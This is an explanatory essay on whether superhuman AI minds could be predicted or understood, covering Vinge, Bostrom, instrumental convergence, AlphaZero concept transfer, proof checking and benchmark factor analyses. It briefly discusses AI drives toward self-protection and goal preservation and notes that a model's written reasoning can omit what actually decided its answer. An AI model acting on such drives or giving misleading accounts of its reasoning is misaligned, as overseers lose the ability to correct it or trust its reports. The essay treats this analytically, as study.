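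The fourth step is also open to doubt. A reader of Arbital asks whether someone could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper to learn its exact moves. This is possible in principle, but would take far too long to be useful in a game. The reader suspects that Deep Blue is only faster than people, not more intelligent. Arbital itself says only that the programmers cannot predict the moves "without machine aid". With enough time or a copy of the machine, a person could predict decisions they could never have reached by their own judgement. The proof must therefore also assume that the person relies on unaided thought and has no more time than the superintelligence.

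Yampolskiy grants that his result leaves room for statistical predictions that are better than chance. Regan (2024), a computer scientist, describes a model that makes such predictions in chess. It gives every legal move a probability by assuming that players tend to prefer good moves but do not always find them. To judge how good each move is, the model relies on strong chess programs, which are at least as capable as the players it predicts. People trying to predict the acts of the most capable mind in existence would have no stronger mind to rely on for such judgements.

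In 1998 Hal Finney argued that people might be able to predict some simple things about how superhuman minds behave. He was considering the popular comparison between people facing such minds and insects facing people, and he pointed out that insects do quite well. A butterfly keeps away from large animals, including humans, some of whom would try to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived around humans without understanding them. The comparison is less encouraging than Finney suggests, because these insects evolved around large animals over a very long time, and the ones with bad instincts died. People would have no such preparation for the first superhuman minds.

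Predicting an outcome can also leave out much of what matters. Yampolskiy argues that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them have harmful side effects. Yudkowsky's passenger can predict that he will reach the airport, but the turns and the speed, which are only steps for the driver, can be the most important outcomes for a pedestrian on the way.

### What intelligence reveals about motives

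Yampolskiy allows observers to know the system's final goals, so his proof does not concern motives. An agent pursues final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals as means to other goals.

Bostrom argued in 1998 that a mind's motives can't be inferred from its intelligence alone. People sometimes expect a sufficiently intelligent mind to rebel against its makers or take up some nobler purpose. He replied that a tendency to revolt in pursuit of a "worthy" goal was at most a law of human psychology, and that a superintelligence might not have a human psychology. He could imagine one whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, and found it implausible only that somebody would choose to build it. He later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the general claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost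 any final goal.

A chess program is a small example of how ability and goal can vary independently. It searches through possible continuations and scores the resulting positions. If a programmer reverses the scores, the program will use the same search to try to lose.

Yudkowsky took nearly the opposite view in the 1998 exchange. He assumed that moral questions have true answers. On that assumption, superintelligent minds would be better than people at finding the ultimate good, and more likely to be influenced by it. If he was right, people could predict that such minds would be motivated by the good, even if no one could yet say what the good was. He admitted that he might be "suicidally wrong" if morality was arbitrary.

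The disagreement is about whether a mind that discovers a moral truth must care about it. Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis can believe in moral truths, as long as they think a mind could know one without caring about it, as a smoker can know that smoking is harmful without wanting to stop.

Goal independence makes motives harder to predict because it takes away the easiest way of inferring them. But the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. To predict what a superhuman mind will want, we have to look at how it came to exist, especially what its makers were trying to build.

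### Means that serve most goals

Much of what a mind does may be predictable even if its final goal is unknown. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means. They would protect themselves, acquire resources, become more capable and try to keep their goals from changing. An agent is less likely to achieve its goal, whatever that is, if it stops existing, runs out of energy or comes to want something else. Bostrom later developed this argument under the name instrumental convergence.

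Arbital illustrates the idea with a giant alien machine of unknown purpose. People who found metal pipes inside it could guess that the builders needed something hard that kept its shape. Superconducting cables would suggest that the builders wanted to move electrical power without waste. The finders could recognise the work of a very capable mind, and understand some of its methods, without learning the machine's purpose.

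In his conclusions, Yampolskiy calls these instrumental goals universal and suggests that they all reduce to one drive, to become the most intelligent agent possible. The argument does not support so strong a claim, because a mind that wanted only to finish one calculation and then switch itself off would have little use for endless resources or ever more intelligence. Yampolskiy also speculates that this drive could produce "superconsciousness" as a side effect, which might make the agent less predictable and so weaken forecasts based on the drive.

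The argument also assumes that goals last. Omohundro expected them to because an agent judges a change to its goals by the goals it has now, and by that standard the change usually looks like a loss. A collector who cared only about stamps would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to them. But this reasoning applies only to an agent that sees the change coming and can prevent it, so goals might still drift through small copying errors that nobody notices.

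The motives of Vinge's merging minds are harder to predict. When two minds with different goals become one, each mind's wish to keep its own goals does not determine what the new mind will want. Self-protection is also a poor basis for predicting what minds without lasting selves will do. The prediction that they will seek energy and materials is more reliable, because a merged mind needs these as much as a separate one does.

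Even where it works, this kind of prediction is too general to answer the question people care about most. Knowing that a mind will look for energy does not tell them whether it will take theirs. Nielsen thought that superintelligent machines might occupy a niche that people hardly use and have little reason to dominate human affairs. He pointed out that either humans or bacteria could be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on how one defines "dominant". Life would then be as predictable as before in areas where people stayed in charge. Vinge found this plausible and suggested that superhuman minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster. He added that there might "still be second and third rate superhumans stuck in our domains".

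### The track hypothesis

Bostrom proposed "a philosophy whose aim is prediction" in the first version of his essay *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997). He made an ambitious attempt at one in his 1998 comment on Vinge and called it the track hypothesis. It links the motives of people before the Singularity to the state of the world long after it.

People will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they should be able to influence its values. Its advanced technology will give it great power to make the world fit those values. A forecaster should therefore list the values that many of the most influential people are likely to hold at the time. For each value, there is a state of the world that contains as much of it as possible, which Bostrom calls an attractor. He expects events to enter one of a small number of "tracks" and then move inexorably towards the attractor at its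 end. If the dominant value were pleasure, for instance, matter throughout the colonised part of space would gradually turn into whatever produces the most pleasure.

If Bostrom is right, one can predict the far future by working out who will build the first superintelligence and what they will care about. These are questions about people and politics before the Singularity, so answering them doesn't require matching a superhuman mind. They are still hard, and a forecaster in 1900 would probably have done badly if asked to name the most influential people of 1950 and their values.

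Bostrom himself mentions several limits on prediction. A serious mistake might lead the makers to create a mind with values they never intended. Even without a mistake, people might not be able to work out which arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure, or imagine what living in such a world would be like. He still thinks people could predict many aspects of how its inhabitants would behave.

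The hypothesis requires the makers to avoid mistakes and one mind, or a group with shared values, to end up in control. Bostrom suspected that such control would emerge. If many independent agents competed instead, he expected economic reasoning to predict some aspects of their behaviour, but their bargains and conflicts could lead to a world none of them wanted. The values must also be definite enough for one state of the world to count as best. That is doubtful for people who want liberty, fairness and happiness but have never decided how to trade them off.

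Predicting events from the makers' values requires, above all, that those values stay the same. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence would "of course" not change its most fundamental values, but he gave no argument for this in the comment. Omohundro's later argument gives some support, within the limits that apply to drift and merging. If values can change after the Singularity, people who knew the makers' values could predict only how events would begin.

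### What physics and computing rule out

Nielsen prefers to avoid the problem of motives by looking for things that no mind could do, whatever it wanted. He used this method against what he called the "Defeatist Hypothesis", the view that prediction is pointless because new technology will make possible everything that physical law allows. He replied that even if technology did reach the limits set by physical law, people still know rather little about where those limits lie and can find out more.

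His examples show how such knowledge grows. Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is one reason physicists think such signals are impossible. In 1982 two groups proved that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Their proof used elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so the limit had gone unnoticed for about half a century.

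Computing has limits of its own. Nielsen's example is Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out a logic circuit's output from a short description of the circuit, which may be enormous. A computer can solve it given enough time, but in Nielsen's account no efficient method exists, even for a quantum computer, so modest cases would already take more time and memory than any machine could have. Vinge had once suggested that a post-Singularity world might be able to reach any goal that people could state, provided they could measure success. After reading Nielsen, he agreed that some clear goals are unattainable.

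Physical limits can also restrict the course of history. Sandberg notes that a civilisation expanding in all directions can reach a volume of at most 4πc³t³/3 after t years, where c is the speed of light. Between year 100 and year 200, this maximum grows eightfold. An economy that doubled every ten years would grow about a thousandfold in the same century. Growth that depends on materials and energy must therefore slow down eventually, whatever kind of mind directs it. Sandberg adds that growth in knowledge, culture or pure value may not depend on resources.

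In 1998, Bostrom was reasonably confident that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation that spread through space as a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Physics sets the wave's maximum speed, but whether it starts at all depends on the superintelligence's motives. It would have to want something that more space and matter would help it get. Vinge had suggested that we see no alien civilisations because they are too strange to interact with. If Bostrom is right about what superintelligences want, the fact that we see no alien civilisations is instead some evidence that no superintelligence has arisen close enough and early enough for its wave to have reached us.

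Some limits on prediction apply to every mind. AI Impacts, a research group, calculated how far ahead anyone could predict the path of a pinball. Each time the ball hits a disk, the uncertainty about its position grows by a factor of about 5. After twelve bounces, an uncertainty the width of an atom has grown roughly 240 million times (5^12), to a few centimetres, which is about the size of a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than the width of an atom, so even a superintelligence could not predict the thirteenth bounce. But it could pick the ball up and put it where it wanted. Where a powerful mind controls events, outcomes may depend less on chance than they do now and more on what the mind wants.

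Arguments from physical limits depend on the physics being right. Yampolskiy quotes both sides of the debate about whether it is. On one side, chemists understand their subject well enough to be confident that no mind, however intelligent, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. On the other, people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth would be able to do, although both had the same kind of brain. The present generation may be wrong to think that it is the first to know the true laws of nature. This is a good reason to distrust lists of what future technology cannot do, but a weaker reason to distrust a limit that has survived a century of attempts to break it. Nuclear reactions can turn lead into gold, but the chemists' claim about reagents still holds.

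Nielsen admitted that limits of this kind were "arguably not so interesting". He was not sure anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop, because people forecast this badly even for their own societies.

### The objection from planning

Bostrom's other objection is that if Vinge's strong unknowability claim were true, people would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because they could not anticipate how anything they did now would affect the world after it.

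Someone choosing between two ways of creating a superhuman mind has a reason to prefer one only if it makes a good result more likely. If nothing about the later world is predictable, the chance of a good result is the same for both, and the choice might as well be random. But if careful work raised that chance even slightly, say from 50% to 51%, it could be well worth doing, although nobody could describe the result in detail.

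Transpolitica replies that the singularity can be urgent even if it is unpredictable. People can expect superintelligent beings to have ideas and intentions that humans cannot now conceive of, and can therefore expect profound changes without knowing what they will be. It compares the situation to one in which a terrorist has connected a powerful nuclear bomb to a trigger. But the comparison works because people know what nuclear bombs do. If they knew nothing about the device's effects, they could not tell whether to disarm it.

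The strong claim still allows one kind of decision. A person content with the present world might try to prevent or delay the Singularity rather than exchange that world for a completely unknown one. But that person would have no basis for choosing between different ways of bringing the Singularity about.

Bostrom's objection shows that nobody can consistently accept the strong claim and also give advice about how the Singularity should begin, as Vinge did when he hoped that the right nudge might direct its course. Vinge's mild claim allows such advice, because progress can become much harder to understand while some ways of starting it remain more dangerous than others. The objection does not prove that the later world is predictable, since the strong claim could make planning useless and still be true.

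## Could people understand minds more capable than their own?

Knowing that a mind will win is different from understanding how it thinks. Vinge's mild unknowability claim is about understanding, and he supported it mainly by comparing people with animals.

### The goldfish comparison

Vinge compares the gap between people and superhuman minds to the gap between goldfish and people. A goldfish may learn that a shadow over its bowl means food, but it knows nothing about the job or mortgage of the person casting the shadow. An article in Reason makes a more extreme comparison, calling events after the Singularity "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

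Vinge thought people might be like a goldfish, which doesn't know that it is missing anything. In 1998 he suggested that people might not recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence and might take it for another force of nature.

The comparison works only if the goldfish fails because of a general rule that no creature can understand a much more intelligent one. The many cases that seem to fit this rule, such as dogs and chimpanzees not understanding mortgages, all involve animals that lack human abilities failing to understand people. If they fail because they lack those abilities, their failure is weak evidence about whether people could understand minds more capable than their own. A separate problem is that the comparison places all minds on a single scale of intelligence.

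### Hanson's reply

Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they can't understand anything in the abstract. He relied on theories of language, logic and computation, which draw a sharp line between general systems and restricted ones. A traffic light can give only a few messages, while a language with words for "not", "if" and "every" can express an unlimited number, including messages about traffic lights and about language itself. Hanson thought our ancestors crossed this line when they acquired general language. On this view, whether one mind can grasp the general nature of another depends mostly on whether it can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds.

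People know something about minds from computer science, neuroscience and the study of animals. Hanson pointed out that Vinge had used these ideas to work out how strange future minds might be. In Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, each Tine is a small pack of dog-like animals that think together, and readers follow these characters without much trouble. Hanson conceded that the best account of future minds might need concepts nobody has developed yet, but he saw little reason to think people could never develop them or learn them from someone who had.

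He also thought the limits of a single brain mattered less than they seem to, because groups can manage systems that no member could manage alone. Damien Sullivan, another of the 1998 critics, wrote in the posts of Finney and colleagues that he had heard no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747. The example is of limited help, though, because engineers divided the aircraft's design into parts that individual people could understand. A superhuman mind might have no reason to divide its work that way.

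Hanson's evidence from computers is weaker still. He claimed that even very stupid programs could understand most things if someone explained them in enough detail, and he mentioned CYC, a long-running project to give a computer common sense by entering facts and rules. Few people would say that a program understands water because it contains the sentence "water is wet". If storing an explanation counted as understanding, people could understand superhuman minds, but that kind of understanding would be of little use.

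Vinge had no decisive argument against this and came to find it more plausible, but he kept his intuition. He apologised for basing it on assumptions about superhuman minds, particularly analogies with distributed computer systems. Hanson granted that future technology might allow "styles of cognition" that are "radically different from ours". He now saw the timing of the Singularity as their central disagreement.

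### The argument from universal computation

Sullivan had a more ambitious reply. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a simple imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. He showed that one such machine, now called a universal Turing machine, can imitate any other whose description is on its tape. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept, a machine of this kind can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Faster computers perform more steps per second, but they can't compute anything that a universal machine couldn't eventually compute.

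In a message headed *Re: The Singularity*, Sullivan (1998) applied this to minds. His argument, with its unstated final step filled in, runs as follows:

1. A superhuman AI would be a program running on a computer.
2. A universal machine can run any program, given enough time and memory.
3. A person can act as a universal machine by following rules and writing down the results.
4. So a person can carry out every step of the AI's thinking.
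5. Anyone who can carry out every step can understand the thinking.

His central idea was that "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer". He thought superhuman minds would be larger and faster than ours but understandable, "both in principle and (eventually) in detail", unless people ran out of memory.

Sullivan thought that believers in superhuman AI could not easily escape this argument. They expect AI to be possible because they think the mind is a kind of computation. If they also claim that AI will become inherently incomprehensible to people, they seem to need a form of thinking that goes beyond computation. He compared this to a joke in Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which describes a programming language called FlooP that can express any computation, and then a more powerful one called GlooP, which cannot exist if the Church–Turing thesis is true. Sullivan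 admitted that he might not be able to prove the believers inconsistent. Vinge conceded part of the point, saying he did not expect superhuman minds to compute effectively with infinite numbers.

Some research suggests that people find the number line obvious because their brains contain neurons arranged like one. In an earlier essay, Sullivan wrote that a superhuman mind might find today's most advanced theorems just as obvious, because they would be built into it. It would start from a point that people took thousands of years to reach, and would quickly go further. Sullivan still thought a broad-minded person with enough time and interest could follow it there, but he noted that he might never find out if he was wrong.

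The physicist David Deutsch, whom Barnum (2012) credits with the idea of a universal quantum computer, later gave a fuller version of the argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that the world is explicable and that people are "universal explainers", able to explain anything that can be explained. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If our brains lack something that no amount of computing could supply, then we could never explain part of the world, and he thinks believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural.

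*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book, describes his position that an AI would also be a universal explainer, not different in kind from a person. Fourmilab's review of the book concludes that the human mind's jump to universality was itself a singularity, and that any forecast of the fate of the Earth or the galaxy that ignores it will fail. If so, the break that Vinge expected has already happened.

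### What a person could do in practice

The argument holds only if a person has as much time and memory as the task needs. Suppose a machine carries out 10^15 steps a second, roughly the rate at which a single advanced AI chip does simple arithmetic. A person who traced one step a second without sleeping would need 10^15 seconds, or about 32 million years, to follow one second of the machine's work.

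Dividing the work helps less than it seems to. If eight billion people could share it perfectly, each would have 125,000 steps to trace, and they would finish in about 35 hours. But they couldn't share it perfectly, because many steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Even after they finished, each person would know only their own 125,000 steps, and perhaps nobody would know what the machine had been thinking about.

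Sullivan acknowledged that a detailed understanding of a more capable mind might be out of date by the time people reached it. He compared the problem to an old computer chip trying to break codes that a much newer chip makes and changes every day. He still counted such outdated knowledge as understanding. It might satisfy historians, but it would not satisfy a government that had to decide within days whether to trust the machine's advice.

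Deutsch can answer that people can have other computers do the tracing for them. That solves the problem of speed but leaves the last step of the argument in doubt. A commenter in the same online discussion said that in kindergarten he could have learned every basic operation that a computer performs. He could therefore have carried out any computation, but he would have had no idea why he was doing it. If he had forgotten part of it, he could not have worked it out again and might not have noticed that it was missing.

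The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with his "Chinese room" thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages, and his answers persuade readers outside that he knows the language. Searle wanted to show that a computer doesn't understand anything just by running a program. That conclusion is much disputed, but the argument against Sullivan relies only on the claim that the man himself does not understand the messages, which few people dispute.

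To understand something, a person usually needs a shorter account of it than a list of its steps. Someone who understands long multiplication, for example, knows why the method works and can spot an absurd answer. The account must also be small enough to think about. People can write down any number of facts, but psychologists estimate that they can hold only about four separate items in mind at once. They get around this limit by grouping items under a single concept, as when a chess master sees eight pieces as one familiar defence. Whether people could understand a superhuman mind in practice therefore depends on whether its thinking can be summarised in concepts they can learn, which the theory of computation doesn't settle.

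Deutsch doesn't seem to think that computing and explaining are the same ability, so he needs a separate reason to believe that people can explain everything. Another commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* doubted that he has one. People couldn't give an example of something they are unable to think of, so the lack of examples is poor evidence that they can explain everything.

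### Truths that may be closed to people

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that some things are beyond human understanding. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property or theory. The property would still be real, and another kind of mind might grasp it easily. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, and McGinn saw no reason why another kind of mind couldn't grasp things that people can't.

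McGinn's example was the link between consciousness and the brain. We observe our own thoughts and feelings by introspection, and we observe brains through the senses, as matter in space. Neither method shows us both. He argued that theories built to explain what we see in the brain would only introduce more physical properties. He concluded that something natural in the brain explains consciousness, but that people cannot form a concept of it.

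The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that McGinn's animals are in a different position from us. A monkey that can't understand electrons can't understand questions about them either, so it is never puzzled by them, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. That difference is real, but being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee being able to understand the answer. If there are questions that people can't even ask, Dennett's argument would not reveal them.

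McGinn gives a reason to think that closure is possible, so Deutsch's view needs an argument. But McGinn doesn't show that a superhuman mind would depend on truths that are closed to people. An engineer could build such a mind, and it could manage a power grid or an army, without either using the missing theory of consciousness. People might then be able to fully understand some of its thinking while other parts remained closed to them, with no simple way to tell in advance which parts those would be.

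### Whose horizon?

These arguments all assume that people stay as they are while other minds grow. Moravec rejected this assumption when he told Vinge that he intended to take part in the change and expected it to make sense to him throughout. In September 1998, Vinge accepted that someone who became greater than human would more properly see the Singularity as a horizon.

Vinge had two reasons for preferring "singularity" to "horizon". First, he thought the change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, whereas people had met earlier technical horizons with the flexible minds they already had. Second, "horizon" suggests that the same person travels towards it and arrives. He compared the change to an embryo growing into a child, which he thought was too great a change to call mere improvement, even though the child includes whatever the embryo was.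 If parts of minds could also split off and merge, he found it hard to see the process as "us" moving along to better things.

Moravec's answer therefore depends on whether the later mind is still the same person. If it is, Moravec himself comes to understand the later world, but if it is a successor with some of his memories, he never does. Gradual change makes it more natural to say that he is the same person, because the mind at each stage could understand the stages just before and after it.

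Alexander Chislenko, who also took part in the 1998 exchange, preferred the term "Concept Horizon", because a horizon depends on the observer and moves with them. He thought most people had already reached theirs, since no one had a good model of how modern civilisation was developing and most had never tried to make one. Further change would therefore seem faster to them, but about as confusing. He expected organisations to do better than individuals, because research groups might build increasingly accurate models of the whole system.

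In the same discussion, Michael Lorrey drew the stronger conclusion that nobody will ever reach the Singularity, because people will see further ahead as they become more capable. This follows only if human understanding improves at least as fast as the world becomes harder to understand. Lorrey assumed that it would, but people who could not afford the improvements, or did not want them, would not see any further ahead, and the world would become too hard for them to understand.

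Vinge described that possibility in the 2008 interview with Orban. One part of society might absorb immense changes and gradually move away from the rest. He found the idea unsettling but not necessarily disastrous, because he expected the people and machines growing more intelligent to be kinder than most past elites. Those left behind would face a real limit on prediction, even if those who had gone ahead never noticed one.

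### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess offers a small test of whether people can learn how a superior mind thinks. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find ideas inside the program that human players lacked and teach them to some of the world's best players.

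AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers inside its neural network. The researchers compared these numbers along the line of play the program preferred with the numbers along lines it had considered and rejected. They treated any pattern that consistently separated the two as a possible concept. To find concepts new to humans, they compared positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from human games and kept the patterns more typical of the program's play.

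They next checked whether each concept could be taught. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions. They kept a concept if this student then chose the same moves as the full program more often in new positions that involved the concept.

Four top grandmasters took part in the final stage. They first tried to find the best moves in puzzles built around the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the final puzzles than on the first ones.

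The result counts against the rule behind the goldfish comparison. A goldfish can't learn anything about a mortgage by studying examples, but these players learned something that way from a mind that would beat them nearly every time, even though the concepts had no names and nobody had explained them in words.

The study does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers showed the grandmasters only concepts that the weaker program had been able to learn. With four players, it is also hard to tell how much of the gain came from the concepts and how much from practice with an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. Chess is also an easy case because people and the program share the same board, rules and goal. People would find it much harder to learn from a superhuman mind working on problems they had never formulated.

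### Checking without understanding

In mathematics, people can sometimes accept a result from a mind they could never understand. A formal proof spells out every step in a precise language, so a fairly simple program can check that each step follows from earlier ones. Lean is a widely used system for writing and checking such proofs. Anyone who trusts the checker can accept the result without following the proof.

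An extreme case in mathematics is a computer proof about Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers where the squares of two add up to the square of the third, such as 3, 4 and 5. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue without making any triple all one colour, but that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, which someone reading 20 characters a second would need more than 300,000 years to read. A computer could check the proof, but the proof gives no simple reason why the limit falls at 7,825.

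On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, which a computer can check long before anyone has understood the ideas in them. The manuscripts without formal proofs still need human readers, and OpenAI warned that they could contain errors.

People still have to understand what a formal proof proves. A checker confirms that the steps lead to the statement as written in Lean, but a mathematician must confirm that this statement matches the claim in the manuscript's title. That is usually much easier than following the proof. The method also requires an exact statement of what would count as success. No one can write down in Lean what it would mean for a policy to be wise, so a superhuman mind's advice about policy would not come with such a proof.

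The evidence from AI models' own reasoning is less encouraging. Many current models write out intermediate steps in words before they answer, and researchers read these steps to find out how a model reached its conclusion. In September 2026 OpenAI said that this reasoning had become harder to read in GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model. Researchers might still learn to read a model's shorthand, as doctors can read each other's notes when patients can't, or they might train the model to write more clearly. But a clear account helps only if it matches what the model actually did, and a model can write one that leaves out whatever decided the answer.

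## What does the idea assume about intelligence?

Arguments about superhuman minds usually rest on four assumptions: that intelligence is a single measurable quantity, that it has no ceiling near the human level, that more of it quickly produces still more, and that it readily converts into power over the world.

Vinge's claim about prediction and Good's intelligence explosion rest on partly different assumptions. Both require that intelligence above the human level be possible. Only the explosion requires intelligence to produce more intelligence quickly, since Vinge regarded very fast change as a plausible side effect and left it out of his two statements of 1998. Neither strictly requires intelligence to be a single quantity, though Good's argument is easier to state if it is. The prediction claim also requires superhuman minds to have enough influence to change history, because a brilliant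 mind that everyone ignored would leave the old models of the future intact. That influence could take a week or a century to arrive without affecting the claim.

### Is intelligence a single quantity?

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives a careful version of the explosion argument. He calls a machine "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" if it is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that people will build AI, that AI+ will follow, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents this.

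This ranking makes sense only if a single scale can compare a mouse, a person and a machine, and Chalmers acknowledges that many people doubt that one can. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor g. Chalmers notes that the statistician Cosma Shalizi considers g a statistical artefact. If every test draws on many separate skills, and the tests share some of those skills, the scores will be correlated even if no single ability causes the correlation. Even if g is real in people, machines might have different patterns of ability.

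Chalmers replies that the argument works without the word "intelligence". It requires an ability that helps a system build systems with more of that ability, and programming is a plausible candidate. The abilities people care about, such as scientific reasoning, must also increase as that ability does. He considers it an open question how many would. An explosion in programming ability might improve scientific reasoning but add little wisdom.

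Researchers have looked for a common factor in AI systems the way they would in people who take a battery of tests. They collect many models' scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and calculate how much of the variation a single factor accounts for. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4%, *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which used ten benchmarks and 156 models, reports 75%.

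The research organisation Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank AI models, where a correlation of 1 means exactly the same order. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a model's rank in one field is a fairly good predictor of its rank in another.

There are also signs of smaller factors. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* found up to three that were stronger than chance would produce, although *One Capability or Many?* found only one. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second factor of borderline significance and named it after Anthropic's Claude models. Models that score high on it are good at tasks that require many independent steps, but worse at vision and mathematics.

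The large factor is weaker evidence for a single ability than it looks. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Phones show the same effect. A phone made in 2026 has a better camera, screen and processor than one made in 2010, so these features correlate strongly across all phones, but that doesn't mean phones have one underlying ability. A stricter test is whether abilities still go together among models released at about the same time. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* raises another possibility, that many benchmarks may measure much the same thing.

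The evidence also covers only one family of machines. Deep Blue could play chess and do nothing else, so abilities do not go together across all machines. Chalmers can accept this, because his argument requires only that they go together in some type of system. A harder problem for him is that benchmarks mostly test skills that are quick to score. They provide little information about negotiation, political judgement or managing a large project over several years.

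A general factor also does not measure how much of an ability a system has. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities and not simply their number. Gaining ten new skills does not by itself make a model more generally intelligent in this sense.

If intelligence is many separate abilities, the explosion argument becomes harder to make, but Vinge's claim is not weakened. People judge one another partly by assuming that abilities go together, so a mind far better than humans in some fields and worse in others would be harder to predict than one that was better at everything by the same amount.

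### Is there room above the human level?

The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh thinks that a runaway in machine intelligence is improbable. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) suggests that intelligence may have limits that arise from its complexity. He compares these to Dunbar's number, an estimate that a person can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships, based on the relation between brain size and group size in primates. He sees no reason to think that such a limit is either close to human intelligence or far above it.

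Like Nielsen, Walsh points to problems that are too hard for any computer to solve in practice. If the work needed to solve a problem doubles with each added item, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. He concedes that such results mostly concern the worst cases, and that AI programs often find good approximate answers to problems they could never solve exactly.

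*Can Intelligence Explode?*, by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012), explores what an upper limit on intelligence would mean. It treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and uses a formula to give every possible agent a score between 0 and 1. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. On this measure, intelligence has an upper bound that machines could approach but never reach.

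In a world of only noughts and crosses, nothing, however fast it ran, could be more intelligent than a perfect player. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it would take an impractical amount of computing, so players can keep improving for a very long time. Hutter expects the real world to be far richer than chess. He doubts that people already achieve their goals almost as well as possible, but says he can't rule it out.

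Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the upper limit of intelligence. The human brain has to fit through a birth canal, run on about 20 watts and send signals through nerves at a tiny fraction of the speed of light, and none of these restrictions applies to a computer. Chess programs are also far stronger than any grandmaster, so the human level was not the limit in at least one demanding field.

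Chalmers considers whether progress might stop at a local peak, where every small change to a system makes it worse although much better designs exist. He thinks designers would often get past such a peak, because they can see a promising design some distance away and "leap" to it, while evolution must move by small steps.

Vinge's argument would be damaged if intelligence had an upper bound not far above the human level. According to Hutter, minds that have reached the bound can differ only in their speed and the information available to them. People could then record what such minds did, replay it in slow motion and understand it, so the minds would be superhuman only in Vinge's weak sense. Hutter thinks it unlikely that people are so near the bound.

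Walsh's own expectations show that the claim about prediction depends little on runaway self-improvement. In 2016, he thought superhuman AI was only 30 or 40 years away, but he expected that people would have to program much of it "painfully" themselves. Someone who shares his view can accept both of Vinge's 1998 statements without contradiction.

### Does more intelligence quickly produce still more?

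Chalmers identifies the crucial assumption of the explosion argument as a "proportionality thesis". It holds that a given increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A simple equation shows how much depends on this:

dI/dt = cI^a

This is the growth equation that Sandberg discusses, with intelligence, I, in place of knowledge. The left-hand side is the rate at which I rises, c sets the overall speed, and a measures how strongly that rate depends on I. The table starts from I = 1 with c = 1 a year.

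| Exponent | Level after t years | After 0.9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.1 | 36 |
| a = 1 | e^t | 2.5 | about 22,000 |
| a = 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 10 | no value, because the level becomes infinite after one year |

With a = 0.5, intelligence keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With a = 1, every doubling takes the same time, about eight months. With a = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many fit into one year. No physical system could follow this last curve to its end, but one might follow it long enough to far exceed human intelligence.

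Two opposite effects determine the exponent a. Better designers make faster progress, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In Bostrom's formula, the rate at which intelligence changes equals the design effort divided by the difficulty of improvement. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays the same, a is 1. If difficulty also grows in proportion to intelligence, a is 0 and intelligence rises by the same amount every year.

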